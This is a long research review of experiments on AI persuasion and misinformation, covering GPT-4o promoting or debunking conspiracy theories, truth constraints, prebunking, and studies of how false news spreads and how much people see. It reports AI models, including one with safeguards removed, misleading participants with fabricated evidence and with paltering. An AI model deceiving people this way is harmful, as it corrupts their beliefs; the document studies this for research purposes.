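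These averages don't show how far individual participants moved. In the first experiment, debunking lowered belief by 40 points or more in 16% of participants, while promotion raised it that much in only 7%. Promotion more often produced small shifts, which suggests that it convinced many people the theory might have some merit, while debunking led a smaller number to abandon it. Part of this difference may come from the scale's upper limit. The average participant started at about 55, and someone who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but can't rise by 40.

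Participants also liked the promoting AI more. In the first experiment they rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.84 for the debunking AI, and said it gave them more new information and was less adversarial. The second experiment produced the same pattern. One summary sentence in the paper gives the opposite result, but the averages for individual questions and the abstract both favour the promoting AI. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, and in the first experiment it rose more among people whom the AI had misled. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues suggest this is because people had chosen theories they found partly credible, so the promoting AI confirmed their suspicions while the debunking AI contradicted them.

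### Correcting the false beliefs

After each promoting conversation, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and in a second conversation an AI rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second, belief ended 3.2 points below its starting level.

One participant began 49% confident that the government spreads "chemtrails", chemicals supposedly hidden in aircraft vapour trails, to control people's behaviour. The participant's confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence, then fell to 10% after the correction.

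People who heard only the debunking ended about 12 or 13 points below their starting level, so those who were misled and then corrected were still more favourable to the theory. The correction also had unusual advantages, because it came within minutes and began with an admission that the AI had lied. A real propagandist would not confess, and a correction would probably come days later and reach only some of the audience.

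The researchers corrected everyone immediately, as ethics required, so the experiments also can't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted. The two-month follow-up in the 2024 trial measured only the effects of debunking. The effects of true arguments may last longer than those of false ones, but nobody has compared them.

### Limiting the AI to accurate claims

In the third experiment, 818 people talked with the standard GPT-4o under a truth constraint, which required it to use only accurate claims in both roles. As in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, an AI system with web search rated the accuracy of each claim. Conversations contained about 12 or 13 specific, checkable claims related to the theory. In the table, claims rated below 40 out of 100 count as false.

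| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief after promotion | Fall in belief after debunking | False claims in promotion | False claims in debunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, with truth constraint | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% | 4.0% |

The constraint reduced the effect of promotion by about 60%, while the small drop in the effect of debunking could be due to chance. The debunking AI had made few false claims without the constraint, so there was little to remove.

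This seems to conflict with the estimate that a political persuader would lose little by dropping inaccurate claims, but the difference is probably due to the subject matter. Someone arguing for a rent cap can replace a false statistic with a true one, while someone arguing that the moon landings were fake has few good true replacements for invented evidence. Requiring persuaders to make only true claims should therefore help truth much more on questions of fact than on questions of policy.

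The constraint also worked partly because the model sometimes failed to promote the theory as instructed. An earlier version of the paper reports that this happened in about 15% of GPT-4o's promoting conversations under the constraint. The model often began by supporting the theory, then argued against it as it introduced accurate facts. These conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. Excluding them, promoting the theory raised belief by about 8 points, while debunking lowered it by about 11. Roughly half of the constraint's effect therefore came from the model not following its instructions and half from its arguments becoming weaker, so the constraint would have less effect on a model that always did as instructed.

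The remaining 8 points appear to come largely from paltering, which means misleading people by selecting and arranging true statements. For example, an AI could suggest that a city is poisoning its water by pointing out that the city changed its treatment chemicals in March, that it held no public hearing, and that hospital admissions rose in April. All of this could be true and still mislead readers if the AI leaves out the flu outbreak that filled the hospitals.

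Promotion worked even when its claims were mostly accurate. In the quarter of conversations rated most accurate, it raised belief by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points in the three experiments, again according to the earlier version. To catch paltering, which is misleading people with true statements, a reader has to notice what a message leaves out, and that takes more knowledge of the subject than checking what it includes.

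### Models that refuse

In their fourth experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested four frontier models, the most capable kind available at the time, with their usual safeguards. They found no consistent advantage for truth across the four. Truth had an advantage with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 because the model almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories, which doesn't show that listeners would have resisted the false arguments.

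FAR.AI's *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied with requests to persuade people on extreme topics such as radicalization, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every persuasion request in the test. A propagandist can choose a model that complies, or remove the safeguards from one that doesn't, as FAR.AI did for the first experiment. Refusals are more useful for stopping careless or casual users, and for keeping a model from misleading people during ordinary work.

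### Debunking within days of an event

Debunkers of the theory that the moon landings were faked have had decades to gather evidence, but rumours about a shooting start before anyone knows much about the attacker. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested AI debunking on people who held conspiratorial views of a recent shooting. One experiment included 472 such people and ran 3 to 11 days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. The other included 1,042 and ran 6 to 8 days after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

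Half the participants discussed their theory with a version of Google's Gemini that tried to talk them out of it. A quarter read a list of 15 checked facts about the event, and the rest debated with Gemini whether cats or dogs make better companions. Debunking lowered belief by 7.0 points more than the pet debate in the Trump experiment and 7.5 points more in the Kirk experiment. It lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the list of facts, respectively. Since the conversations lasted only about seven minutes, answering a person's own reasons seems to matter even when there is little evidence to present.

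The AI also adapted its approach to how much people knew about the event. After the assassination attempt on Trump, when the gunman's motives were unknown, it relied less on facts and more on urging caution and asking questions than it did in conversations about older theories. More information was available about Kirk's killer, and in those conversations the AI argued much as it did about older theories.

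These effects are smaller than the 12 or 13 points in the two-sided experiments, but these participants already leaned towards a theory, whereas the two-sided experiments selected people who were undecided. Neither experiment on rumours had an AI promoting them, so they can't show which side has the advantage in breaking news. An AI promoting a rumour would also benefit from the lack of established facts, because there would be less to contradict its inventions.

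The later effects were mixed. Two months after the first experiment, police caught another gunman on Trump's property. People who had had the debunking conversation had about half the odds of saying that only a few powerful people would ever know the truth about this second incident. But in the Kirk experiment, debunking had no detectable effect on beliefs about a mass shooting at a Michigan church that happened a few weeks later. It seemed to reduce belief in other popular conspiracy theories by 3.3 points, but this was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for who had returned for the follow-up.

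In 34 conversations, the AI wrongly claimed that Kirk had not been murdered, presumably because the killing happened after its training data ended. A debunking system that answers thousands of people about breaking news needs reliable, current information, or it will spread errors itself.

### Warning people in advance

Prebunking means showing people a weakened version of a false claim, together with the facts, before they meet the full version. Writing prebunking messages by hand is slow. In *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model could write them instead. They ran the experiment in August 2024 with 4,293 registered US voters, and *Royal Society Open Science* published it two years later.

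The team chose five false rumours about elections, such as widespread voter fraud and hacked voting machines. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a warning about each one, using an article that promoted the rumour and verified information from the US government's cybersecurity agency. Some participants read the warning, and others read an article about remote work. Everyone then read an article, adapted from the right-wing news site Breitbart, that promoted the rumour.

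Confidence in the rumour rose from 4.89 to 5.32 on a scale of 0 to 10 among people who had not read a warning, and went from 4.85 to 4.78 among those who had. The warnings' protective effect of about half a point was similar for Republicans, Democrats and independents, and was smaller but still detectable a week later. The warnings also limited the loss of confidence that officials would count votes accurately nationwide, but that benefit disappeared within a week.

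The warnings helped most where the misinformation was most persuasive. An article claiming that voter rolls were full of fraudulent names raised confidence by one point among readers who had not been warned, but by only 0.05 points among those who had. An article about late vote counts had no persuasive effect on average, and the warning against it had no detectable effect.

Linegar and colleagues found no sign that warnings written with human help worked better than fully automatic ones. However, they refined their instructions on the voter-fraud rumour and then used them to generate warnings about the others, so they were comparing different rumours as well as different ways of writing. Savat (2026) notes in *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds* that people still had to develop and refine the instructions.

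The automatic warnings also depended on facts that officials had already checked. Betsy Sinclair, one of the researchers, says in Caltech's *Using AI to thwart election misinformation* that such information is still expensive to produce. The government page that supplied it for this experiment has since gone offline.

General warnings might work without having to anticipate each rumour. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) had 100 simulated readers rate 2,000 AI-written claims, with and without a briefing about misinformation. The briefings made the claims less believable regardless of how the AI had generated them, though simulated readers may follow a briefing more faithfully than people do. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a brief lesson on AI had a protective effect. If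 such lessons make people resist AI arguments in general, they would also make accurate arguments less persuasive.

### Believing and repeating

In the two-sided experiments without a truth constraint, about a quarter of the promoting AI's claims were false, yet it was as persuasive as the debunking AI and people thought its arguments were better. As in Hackenburg and colleagues' political conversations, people seem unable to check claims as they hear them. Their existing beliefs probably helped them little, because the researchers had chosen undecided people.

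Practice with an AI that helps people check claims doesn't seem to solve this. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, found that the AI's help made people less likely to believe misinformation but didn't give them a lasting ability to tell true from false on their own. In one conversation, a participant who thought a genuine report about voting in Kyrgyzstan was fake became certain it was real after the AI supplied background. The participant was right to trust this AI, but had no obvious way to tell it from one that invented the background.

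The evidence on what people would repeat is more hopeful. In the fourth experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues also had participants write mock social media posts. Debunking greatly improved the posts, while promotion had little effect. People apparently apply a stricter standard to what they say in public than to what they find plausible in private, perhaps because sharing a falsehood could damage their reputation. Promotion may also have had little effect because it left the average participant at just under 70 out of 100, which is more a suspicion than a conviction, and people may not want to post suspicions.

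This difference could help true arguments spread more than false ones. Suppose, as a made-up example, that each AI persuades 100 people, and that 10 of those persuaded by the debunking then post about it, compared with only 2 of those persuaded by the promotion. The false argument would get a fifth as many posts, even though the two AIs were equally persuasive.

It is unclear how much protection this gives outside an experiment. Nobody was going to read the mock posts, so participants had no audience to please or critics to fear. Their answers are still some evidence of real behavior, since earlier research cited by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that people's stated willingness to share political articles correlates with actual sharing on Twitter. But committed believers, whom these experiments excluded, may be much less hesitant to post. And someone with a network of AI-run accounts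 doesn't need persuaded readers to post anything, because the accounts can spread the message themselves.

Conspiracy theories may also be unusually easy to refute. David Rand, who worked on both the 2024 trial and the two-sided experiments, told the *Wall Street Journal*, in an interview carried by To Vima, that such theories are particularly vulnerable to evidence because most are highly implausible. If he is right, it is discouraging that the false arguments persuaded people as much as the true ones did, because the false side had weaker material. Listeners would have even less reason to doubt an invented but unremarkable story, such as one about a hospital quietly turning away uninsured patients.

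## Whether false news spreads further than true news

Asking people to write mock posts shows what they might share, but researchers count reposts to measure what people actually share. In the best-known count, false news spread much further than true news.

### Twitter from 2006 to 2017

Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, studied about 126,000 rumour cascades on Twitter. A cascade starts with one person's tweet and includes everyone who retweets it, directly or through someone else. A rumour has many cascades if many people tweet it independently. About 3 million people spread the rumours more than 4.5 million times.

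The researchers used six fact-checking sites, including Snopes and PolitiFact, to judge whether stories were true. When more than one site had checked a story, their verdicts agreed 95% to 98% of the time. The researchers searched for replies that linked to these sites, traced them to the tweets they answered, and then looked for other tweets with the same text, picture or link. They found 82,605 false cascades, 24,409 true ones and 19,287 that were partly true.

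The top 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true ones rarely reached more than 1,000. These figures include only people who retweeted a story. True stories also took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people, but this comparison rests on very few true cascades, since the largest had only 1,649 users, compared with 46,895 for the largest false one.

Only 39% of false tweets and 25% of true ones got any retweets, according to the study's supplement. The average false cascade had about 43 users and the average true one about 8, so a minority of widely shared falsehoods must account for much of the difference.

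People who spread false stories had fewer followers, were less active and had joined Twitter more recently, so a larger audience can't explain the result. After adjusting for such differences, Vosoughi and colleagues found that the odds of a retweet were 1.71 times as high for false stories as for other stories. The claim that false news is 70% more likely to be retweeted comes from this figure, and it is about right when retweets are rare. If a true story has a 1% chance of a retweet, a false one has a 1.7% chance. But if the true story's chance is 25%, the false one's is 36%, which is only about 45% higher.

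Vosoughi and colleagues suspected that false stories spread because they are more novel. For about 5,000 users, they compared the rumours each user retweeted with a sample of tweets posted in the previous 60 days by accounts that user followed. Using software that sorts text by topic, they found that false rumours differed from the earlier tweets more than true rumours did. Replies to false stories also contained more words expressing surprise and disgust, while replies to true ones expressed more sadness, anticipation, joy and trust. The researchers don't claim that novelty caused the retweets.

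Vosoughi, Roy and Aral first removed the 13% of accounts that a detection program rated as probable bots. When they put these accounts back, true and false cascades grew by similar proportions, so they concluded that people were responsible for false news spreading further. Their data end in 2016, before language models could write distinct messages for each automated account, so this conclusion applies only to older kinds of bots.

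### Which stories fact-checkers choose

The study's main sample included only stories that a fact-checking site had investigated. Fact-checkers rarely investigate routine news, such as a city council passing its budget, so the sample leaves out most of it. The study can compare true and false stories whose accuracy was contested, but it can't show whether false stories spread further than routine accurate reports.

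Fact-checkers' choice of stories could even create an apparent difference where none exists. Suppose there are 100 false stories and 100 true ones, and in each group 10 stories get 1,000 retweets each and 90 get 10 each. The average is 109 in both groups. Now suppose fact-checkers investigate all 10 popular false stories and 10 of the obscure ones, but choose 20 true stories because they sound odd, regardless of popularity. The false stories they check will average 505 retweets, and the true ones about 109.

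To test for this kind of bias, Vosoughi and colleagues collected a second sample without the fact-checking sites. A program searched about 3 million English-language tweets from 2016 for rumours, and three students investigated what it found. They discarded items that weren't rumours or that one of the six sites had already checked, which left 169 rumours with 13,240 cascades. The students worked separately, and all three agreed on 90% of the verdicts. False rumours again spread further. At least one person retweeted 27% of false tweets, compared with 16% of true ones, and the largest false cascade had 1,565 users, compared with 128 for the largest true one.

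This is good evidence that the fact-checking sites' choices didn't create the whole difference. But the program searched for rumours people were already spreading, so the second sample also leaves out ordinary news and, as the researchers acknowledge, may underrepresent stories that never caught on.

### Larger cascades with the same shape

Vosoughi and colleagues also reported that false stories spread in deeper and broader cascades than true ones, with longer chains of people retweeting one another and more people at the same distance from the original tweet. Many readers took this to mean that false news spreads more from person to person, and less through a few accounts with large followings, than true news does.

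Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, pointed out that larger cascades tend to be deeper and broader whatever they are about. When they used the same Twitter data to compare true and false cascades that had reached the same number of people, the differences in shape almost disappeared. Matching by size doesn't automatically remove such differences, since videos, pictures, news and petitions still spread in different patterns when the researchers compared cascades of equal size.

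False cascades were still larger in the reanalysis, so the main finding holds, but the likely explanation changes. In Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?*, Ugander says false stories are more likely to reach 100 people, but that the ones that do spread in much the same way as true stories that reach 100 people. The simplest interpretation is that each person who sees a false story is more likely to pass it on. If so, reducing the influence of large accounts or flagging long chains of retweets would slow true stories as much as false ones. Ugander prefers measures that make people less willing to share falsehoods in particular, such as asking them to think about accuracy first.

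A small difference in infectiousness can produce a large difference in cascade size. If each person who shares a story leads *R* others to share it, on average, and *R* is below 1, every cascade eventually stops and the average cascade has 1/(1 − *R*) people. An average of 43 people for false stories implies an *R* of about 0.98, and an average of 8.3 for true stories implies 0.88. Under these assumptions, the relative fitness of false stories would be about *a* = 1.11, not the 1.7 suggested by the retweet odds, and checkers would have to catch only 10% of falsehoods in each round to cancel that advantage.

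The retweet odds and the cascade averages differ partly because only the retweet odds adjust for the size of the original tweeter's audience. The calculation is also crude, because it gives everyone an audience of the same size. If it were accurate, far fewer tweets would have gone without a retweet.

True and false rumours may differ in when they spread, even if their cascades have the same shape. Pröllochs and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media*, analysed 126,301 Twitter cascades and found that sharing fell as rumours aged, and fell more for false ones. They also found that false rumours spread more readily once they were deep in a chain, which they attribute to people copying others. If false rumours spread mostly early, a correction that arrives days later will come after most of the sharing.

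### Studies that find the reverse

By contrast, *Diffusion of Community Fact-Checked Misinformation on Twitter* (2022) found that posts Twitter's volunteer fact-checkers marked as misleading got about 37% fewer retweets than posts they marked as not misleading. The volunteers were using Birdwatch, the pilot version of Community Notes, a programme in which users write notes on posts and rate one another's notes.

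The volunteers' choices probably explain part of this. They tend to write notes about influential accounts, and a post that someone defends as accurate may be especially prominent. But influence doesn't seem to explain all of it. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found that misleading tweets still got fewer retweets and likes after adjusting for measures of the account's influence.

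Neither design takes a random sample of true and false posts. The fact-checkers' true stories are claims that someone doubted, while the volunteers' true posts are claims that someone thought worth defending. This difference could reverse the result even if people treat falsehood the same way in both samples. *From News Source Sharers to Post Viewers* (2024) concludes more cautiously that some misinformation spreads faster than the truth and some doesn't, so other features of the posts must matter.

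Studies that classify sources instead of claims give a different answer. *Combating fake news by empowering fact-checked news spread via topology-based interventions* (2021) reports that Cinelli and colleagues found no difference between how COVID-19 information spread from reliable sources and from questionable ones. This method includes ordinary news, but *Moral Emotions Shape the Virality of COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* (2022) notes that an unreliable source can publish true stories and a reliable one can publish false ones.

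### Outrage

McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, tested whether outrage might give falsehood an advantage. They analysed more than a million Facebook links and 44,529 tweets, mostly classifying links by the quality of the website they came from. In some comparisons, the same users had posted links from both good and bad sources, which reduces the chance that a difference in audience explains the results.

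Links from low-quality sources drew more "angry" reactions than links from trustworthy sources in all four Facebook datasets. On Twitter, the odds that replies contained outrage were between 1.35 and 2.66 times as high for links from low-quality sources. Outrage was also associated with more sharing for both kinds of source. On Facebook, this association was slightly stronger for misinformation. On Twitter, it was stronger for misinformation in two datasets and for trustworthy news in the third.

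These associations probably overstate how much outrage increases sharing. The Twitter measure records whether any outrage appears in the replies, and a widely shared tweet gets more replies, so it has more chances to attract an angry one. The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which 730 Americans rated how likely they were to share 20 headlines, some true and some false. People were more willing to share the headlines that provoked more outrage, and the effect was about the same for true and false ones. Overall, they were about equally willing to share true and false headlines.

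Outrage would then help falsehood spread mainly because low-quality sources provoke more of it. Suppose 30% of posts from trustworthy sources provoke outrage. The average odds ratio on Twitter, 1.86, then implies that about 44% of posts from low-quality sources do. If outrage increases sharing by 20%, the content-bias formula gives *a* = 1.03. If it multiplies sharing by 2.4, the lowest of the Twitter estimates, the formula gives *a* = 1.14.

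McLoughlin and colleagues also found that Facebook users more often shared links without opening them when the links attracted angry reactions, though links that attracted other emotional reactions showed a similar pattern. The researchers argue that reminders about accuracy may do little to stop people from sharing outrageous stories, because people may share them to show where they stand. In a second experiment, with 745 people, outrage had no detectable effect on how well participants told true headlines from false ones, so people may know that a story is doubtful and share it anyway.

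### False posts made with AI

Since 2025, researchers have begun to compare false posts made with AI to other false posts. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) studied 82,076 misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter) from January 2023 to January 2025. Every post had a Community Note that other users had rated helpful. About 7.3% contained AI-generated material.

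The AI-generated posts got 15.9% more reposts, 19.3% more likes and 12.3% more views than the other posts, after adjustment for topic, tone, media type and the author's account. Yet they came from accounts with fewer followers on average, and a language model rated 77% of them low in believability, compared with 62% of the other posts. They were also almost twice as likely to be about entertainment. Many people may have shared them because they were funny or striking, without believing them.

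People may not have been much more eager to pass these posts on. With the adjustments, the posts got 16% more reposts and 12% more views, or only about 3% more reposts per view. Without the adjustments, they got 17% more reposts and 40% more views, or about 17% fewer reposts per view. Some of their wider spread may therefore come from X's ranking system showing them to more people, perhaps because they attract likes.

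AI also had a small effect on the overall spread of false posts in this period. If the 7.3% of false posts made with AI get 16% more reposts than the rest, the average for all false posts rises by about 1%. If AI made half of all false posts and the advantage stayed the same, the average would rise by 8%.

*The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) looked at the most successful posts instead of the average. It defined a post as viral if its retweets, likes and replies put it in the top 1% for that month among posts with the same kind of media. AI-generated images made up 1.56 times as large a share of viral misinformation as of all misinformation, and AI-generated videos 1.25 times. For example, if 10% of misleading images were AI-generated, about 16% of the viral ones would be. AI's share of viral posts was especially high in mid-2024 and mid-2025.

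All such comparisons depend on recognizing AI-generated material. Drolsbach and colleagues had a language model read the Community Notes, not the posts themselves, and counted a post as AI-generated if a note mentioned that it was. An AI-generated fake that nobody recognized as AI would count as an ordinary false post, or be missing from the data if nobody wrote a note. Popular posts also attract more scrutiny, so volunteers may be more likely to identify the AI-generated posts that went viral, which would make such posts seem to spread further than they do.

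This method is particularly bad at finding AI-generated text, because a paragraph from a good language model usually has no obvious flaw like the extra finger in some artificial images. Only 13% of the AI-generated posts had no picture or video, compared with 30% of the others. The results are therefore mostly about fake pictures and videos, and provide little evidence about the cheap persuasive writing in the experiments on political opinions and conspiracy theories.

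They also can't separate the effect of being false from the effect of being made with AI, because every post in the sample was misleading. *When GenAI Meets Fake News* (2025), a study of images on Reddit, has a more informative design, which distinguishes posts with only misinformation, posts with only AI-generated images, and posts with both.

### Differences by topic and platform

On Twitter, a story's topic mattered at least as much as its truth. Vosoughi and colleagues' counts for political and other stories show how much:

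| Stories | Tweets with at least one retweet | Users in the largest cascade |
|---|---|---|
| False, political | 63% | 46,895 |
| True, political | 37% | 1,649 |
| False, other topics | 26% | 35,016 |
| True, other topics | 18% | 1,647 |

False stories did better within each group, but a true political story was more likely to be retweeted than a false story about something else. Among false stories, those about politics had the largest cascades on average, followed by those about terrorism and war, while those about business and natural disasters were near the bottom. Topic was not important for the very largest cascades, since even the largest cascades of true stories were small, whether or not the stories were political.

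*Reconstruction of the socio-semantic dynamics of political activist Twitter networks*, a study of the 2017 French presidential election, found that false stories were shared an average of 27.3 times each, and articles debunking them 7.1 times. Debunking articles are a poor stand-in for true news, because they interest mainly people who have heard the rumour. Despite the higher average per story, links to the false stories were very rare overall, with only 4,888 shares in a collection of 60 million tweets.

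There is much less evidence from other platforms. Friggeri and colleagues (2014) followed about 4,000 rumours on Facebook and found that true ones got more shares per rumour, but their cascades were similar in depth to those of false ones. Vosoughi and colleagues reply that this study was smaller and too early to capture the rise of false news after 2013. They add that a rumour can get more shares without spreading more deeply or quickly, for instance because more people post it independently. In their own data, however, true and false rumours both averaged about 50 cascades, so counting by rumour would not have removed the lead of false rumours on Twitter.

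The spread of AI-generated posts may also differ by platform. In a small sample, *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) found more items on Facebook but greater virality on X. A finding about retweets in 2016 may not apply even to X today, since the company has changed its ranking system and who can buy a check mark.

There is strong evidence that false versions of contested political claims spread further than true ones on Twitter before 2017. We still don't know whether false or true news spreads further in general, because none of the studies reviewed here compares a random sample of false posts with a random sample of accurate ones.

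## How much false and machine-made content people actually see

False stories may spread further than true ones and still matter little to most people if they seldom see them. The most careful measurements of exposure come from the 2016 and 2020 US elections and provide a baseline from before language models were widely used.

### False news sites in 2016 and 2020

Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, matched 16,442 active Twitter accounts to voter registration records so that most of the accounts would belong to real people. They reconstructed each person's feed from a sample of tweets by the accounts that person followed, and looked at the links to political web pages. They classified websites rather than individual stories, and counted a site as a fake news source if it looked like a news outlet but lacked the procedures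 news outlets use to ensure accuracy.

Between August and early December 2016, 5.0% of the political links in these feeds led to fake news sources. Sites that published almost nothing but fabrications accounted for 0.7%, and the rest of the fake news links led to sites with a more mixed record, such as Infowars.

Even 5.0% overstates what a typical voter saw, because 1% of the people in the study received 80% of the links to fake news sources. The 1% whose feeds contained the most political links of any kind received 12% of all political links and 74% of those to fake news sources. These figures imply that about 31% of the political links in their feeds led to fake news sources, compared with about 1.5% for everyone else.

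After excluding the most extreme accounts, Grinberg and colleagues estimated the average person's share at 1.18%. That person had 204 links to fake news sources in their feed during the last month of the campaign, and would have seen about ten of them if, as the researchers assumed, people saw 5% of what was in their feeds.

Sharing was even more concentrated. Only 0.1% of the group, about 16 of 16,442 people, posted 80% of the links to fake news sources. Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, therefore studied a much larger group of 664,391 registered voters during the 2020 election. In that group, 2,107 people (0.3%) posted 80% of the links. These "supersharers" were 58 years old on average, and 59% were women.

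About 5.2% of the voters in the study followed at least one supersharer. Fake news sources supplied 4.1% of the political news available to the average follower, compared with 1.7% for the average voter. Supersharers provided about a quarter of the fake news available to their followers.

The 2020 study found little sign that supersharers were automated. At most 7% looked like bots, and three quarters of the average supersharer's tweets were retweets, apparently made by hand. Grinberg and colleagues had suspected that many of the most active accounts in 2016 were partly automated.

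These people didn't need a machine to write for them, because they mostly passed on what others had written. Their influence came from their audience. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues roughly estimate that the presidential campaigns would have had to spend $20 million on advertising to reach as many people. A language model can write plenty of posts for a propagandist, but it doesn't supply that audience. Networks of convincing fake accounts might gradually build one, though.

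Twitter is also a small part of what people watch and read. *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem* (Allen, Howland and colleagues, 2020) combined data on Americans' use of television, computers and phones. News of any kind made up at most 14.2% of their daily media use, and they got about five times as much news from television as from the internet. *There probably isn't as much fake news in the media* (Lu, 2020) reports that fake news took up 0.15% of their total media time. For someone who spends eight hours a day on media, that is about 43 seconds.

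Experiments often present a very different mix of real and fake news from what people see in daily life. *The news we use*, a review of the materials in psychological studies of fake news, found that 35.8% of studies showed participants equal numbers of real and fake stories. Such experiments can compare how people react to each kind, but they don't measure how often people see each kind outside the study.

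### The argument over low exposure

Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) reviewed this kind of evidence in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*. They argue that most people see little false and inflammatory content, while a small fringe who often go looking for it see a great deal. They identify three common misperceptions: that average exposure to this content is high, that algorithms are largely responsible for the exposure, and that social media is a primary cause of wider problems such as polarization.

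Researchers disagree about how reassuring this is. According to Scientific American, the issue of *Nature* that carried the review also carried a commentary calling online misinformation a "bigger threat to democracy" than people think. Average exposure can be low and the harm still serious if the few people who see a lot of false content are the ones who might act on it. Budak and colleagues accept this. Reissman's *What public discourse gets wrong about misinformation online* reports that one of their recommendations is to measure exposure and mobilization among extremist fringes.

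People who rarely visit false news sites may still not see false claims corrected. Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues, in *Inattention and Differential Exposure*, studied Americans around the 2020 and 2022 elections and found that heavily skewed online news diets were rare. Yet news reports that questioned claims of election fraud often didn't reach the public, and the myth of widespread fraud persisted. Someone can hear a false claim from a politician or a neighbour without visiting a false news site, and may see little news of any kind that would contradict it.

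The counting method is another weakness. Classifying whole websites misses false claims on respectable sites, and counting links misses pictures, videos and plain text. Most importantly, the method misses accurate stories that leave people with a false impression.

### Exposure multiplied by effect

Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) showed how much those stories can matter. Their paper in *Science* estimated how 13,206 links about vaccines affected Americans' willingness to be vaccinated against COVID-19. They used experiments to measure how seeing different stories changed people's intentions, then used crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to extend the results to other links. Finally, they weighted each link's estimated effect by the number of people who had viewed it on Facebook:

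total effect = sum over all links of (views × effect per view)

A less persuasive story can do more harm than a more persuasive one if enough people see it. Suppose a hoax deters 2 in 1,000 people who see it from getting vaccinated, and a factually accurate but misleading story deters 1 in 1,000. If 100,000 people see the hoax and 10 million see the story, the hoax deters 200 people and the story deters 10,000.

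According to a summary by CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre, Facebook links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation reduced people's intention to get vaccinated more per view than unflagged links did. But in total, flagged links lowered the average user's intention by only 0.05 percentage points, while unflagged links that cast doubt on vaccines lowered it by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

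Since unflagged links had less effect per view, they must have had more than 46 times as many views as flagged links. If flagged links had twice the effect per view, for example, unflagged links must have had about 92 times as many views.

One *Chicago Tribune* story, about a healthy doctor who died after being vaccinated, reached nearly 55 million people on Facebook. Readers could easily take it as evidence that the vaccine was dangerous, although a single death cannot show how large a risk is or even whether the vaccine caused it. The effect resembles paltering, which is the use of true statements to mislead, even if the newspaper did not intend to mislead.

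VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* reports the researchers' estimate that about 3 million more Americans would have been vaccinated without this content. The loss of 2.3 points among 233 million users is about 5.4 million people who no longer intended to get the vaccine, so the estimate implies that a little over half of them would otherwise have gotten it.

The absolute numbers are less certain than the comparison. Participants in an experiment look at a story because someone asks them to, while a "view" on Facebook may be a headline that someone scrolls past, so the experiments may overstate the effect of a view. If they overstate it equally for both kinds of link, the ratio of 46 doesn't change. The ratio would be too high if each additional worrying story affects people less, because unflagged stories were the ones people saw repeatedly. However, the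 data covered only links, so the researchers call their total a lower bound.

Flagging may also have contributed to the gap. Facebook reduced the distribution of posts that its partner fact-checkers rated false, so some flagged stories might have reached many more people if nobody had checked them. The result doesn't show, then, that outright falsehoods would be harmless on a platform without fact-checking.

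The vaccine study is consistent with the two papers that found low exposure, the 2020 estimate of media time and the 2024 review. Duncan Watts was an author of all three. Few people saw outright fake news, so its total effect was small. But someone who wants to discourage vaccination has little need to invent stories if there are enough frightening true ones to circulate, and MIT Sloan (2024) describes much of the harmful content as coming from mainstream news sources. People would then see more true content than false while their beliefs became less accurate.

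### Growing supply

*AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (Weedon, François and Ponak, 2026) reports on a meeting at Columbia University about "AI slop", synthetic content that people generate quickly and in bulk to attract attention. The participants couldn't agree on a definition, partly because not all slop is deceptive. For example, pictures that blended Jesus with shrimp spread widely on Facebook in 2024, and few viewers can have mistaken them for photographs. But investigators found that spam networks had posted many of the pictures and later sent users to scam websites or pages full of advertising.

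Many producers of false or machine-made content are trying to make money. Hello Rayo's *False information spread following Southport stabbings made by AI for profit* cites a count of 2,089 AI-generated websites that look like news pages, some of which earn advertising income. Full Fact found Facebook pages with names such as "Britain Awakens" posting heartwarming invented stories about UK politicians. People apparently based in Vietnam managed most of the pages. Such flattering stories can attract clicks even though they may be of little use as foreign propaganda.

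Political campaigns have increased their output too. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that at least one pro-Kremlin site published more articles after its operators began using generative AI. The state-backed campaign that Wack and colleagues studied also published more, with no detectable loss of credibility. But exposure grows only if the extra articles attract new readers or lead existing ones to read more. If a site doubles its number of articles and its 100,000 readers still open one article a day each, the average readership of each article halves.

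Estimates of how much of the web is machine-made have the same problem. They count pages regardless of how many people read them, so the machine-made share of new text could exceed half with little change in what people read.

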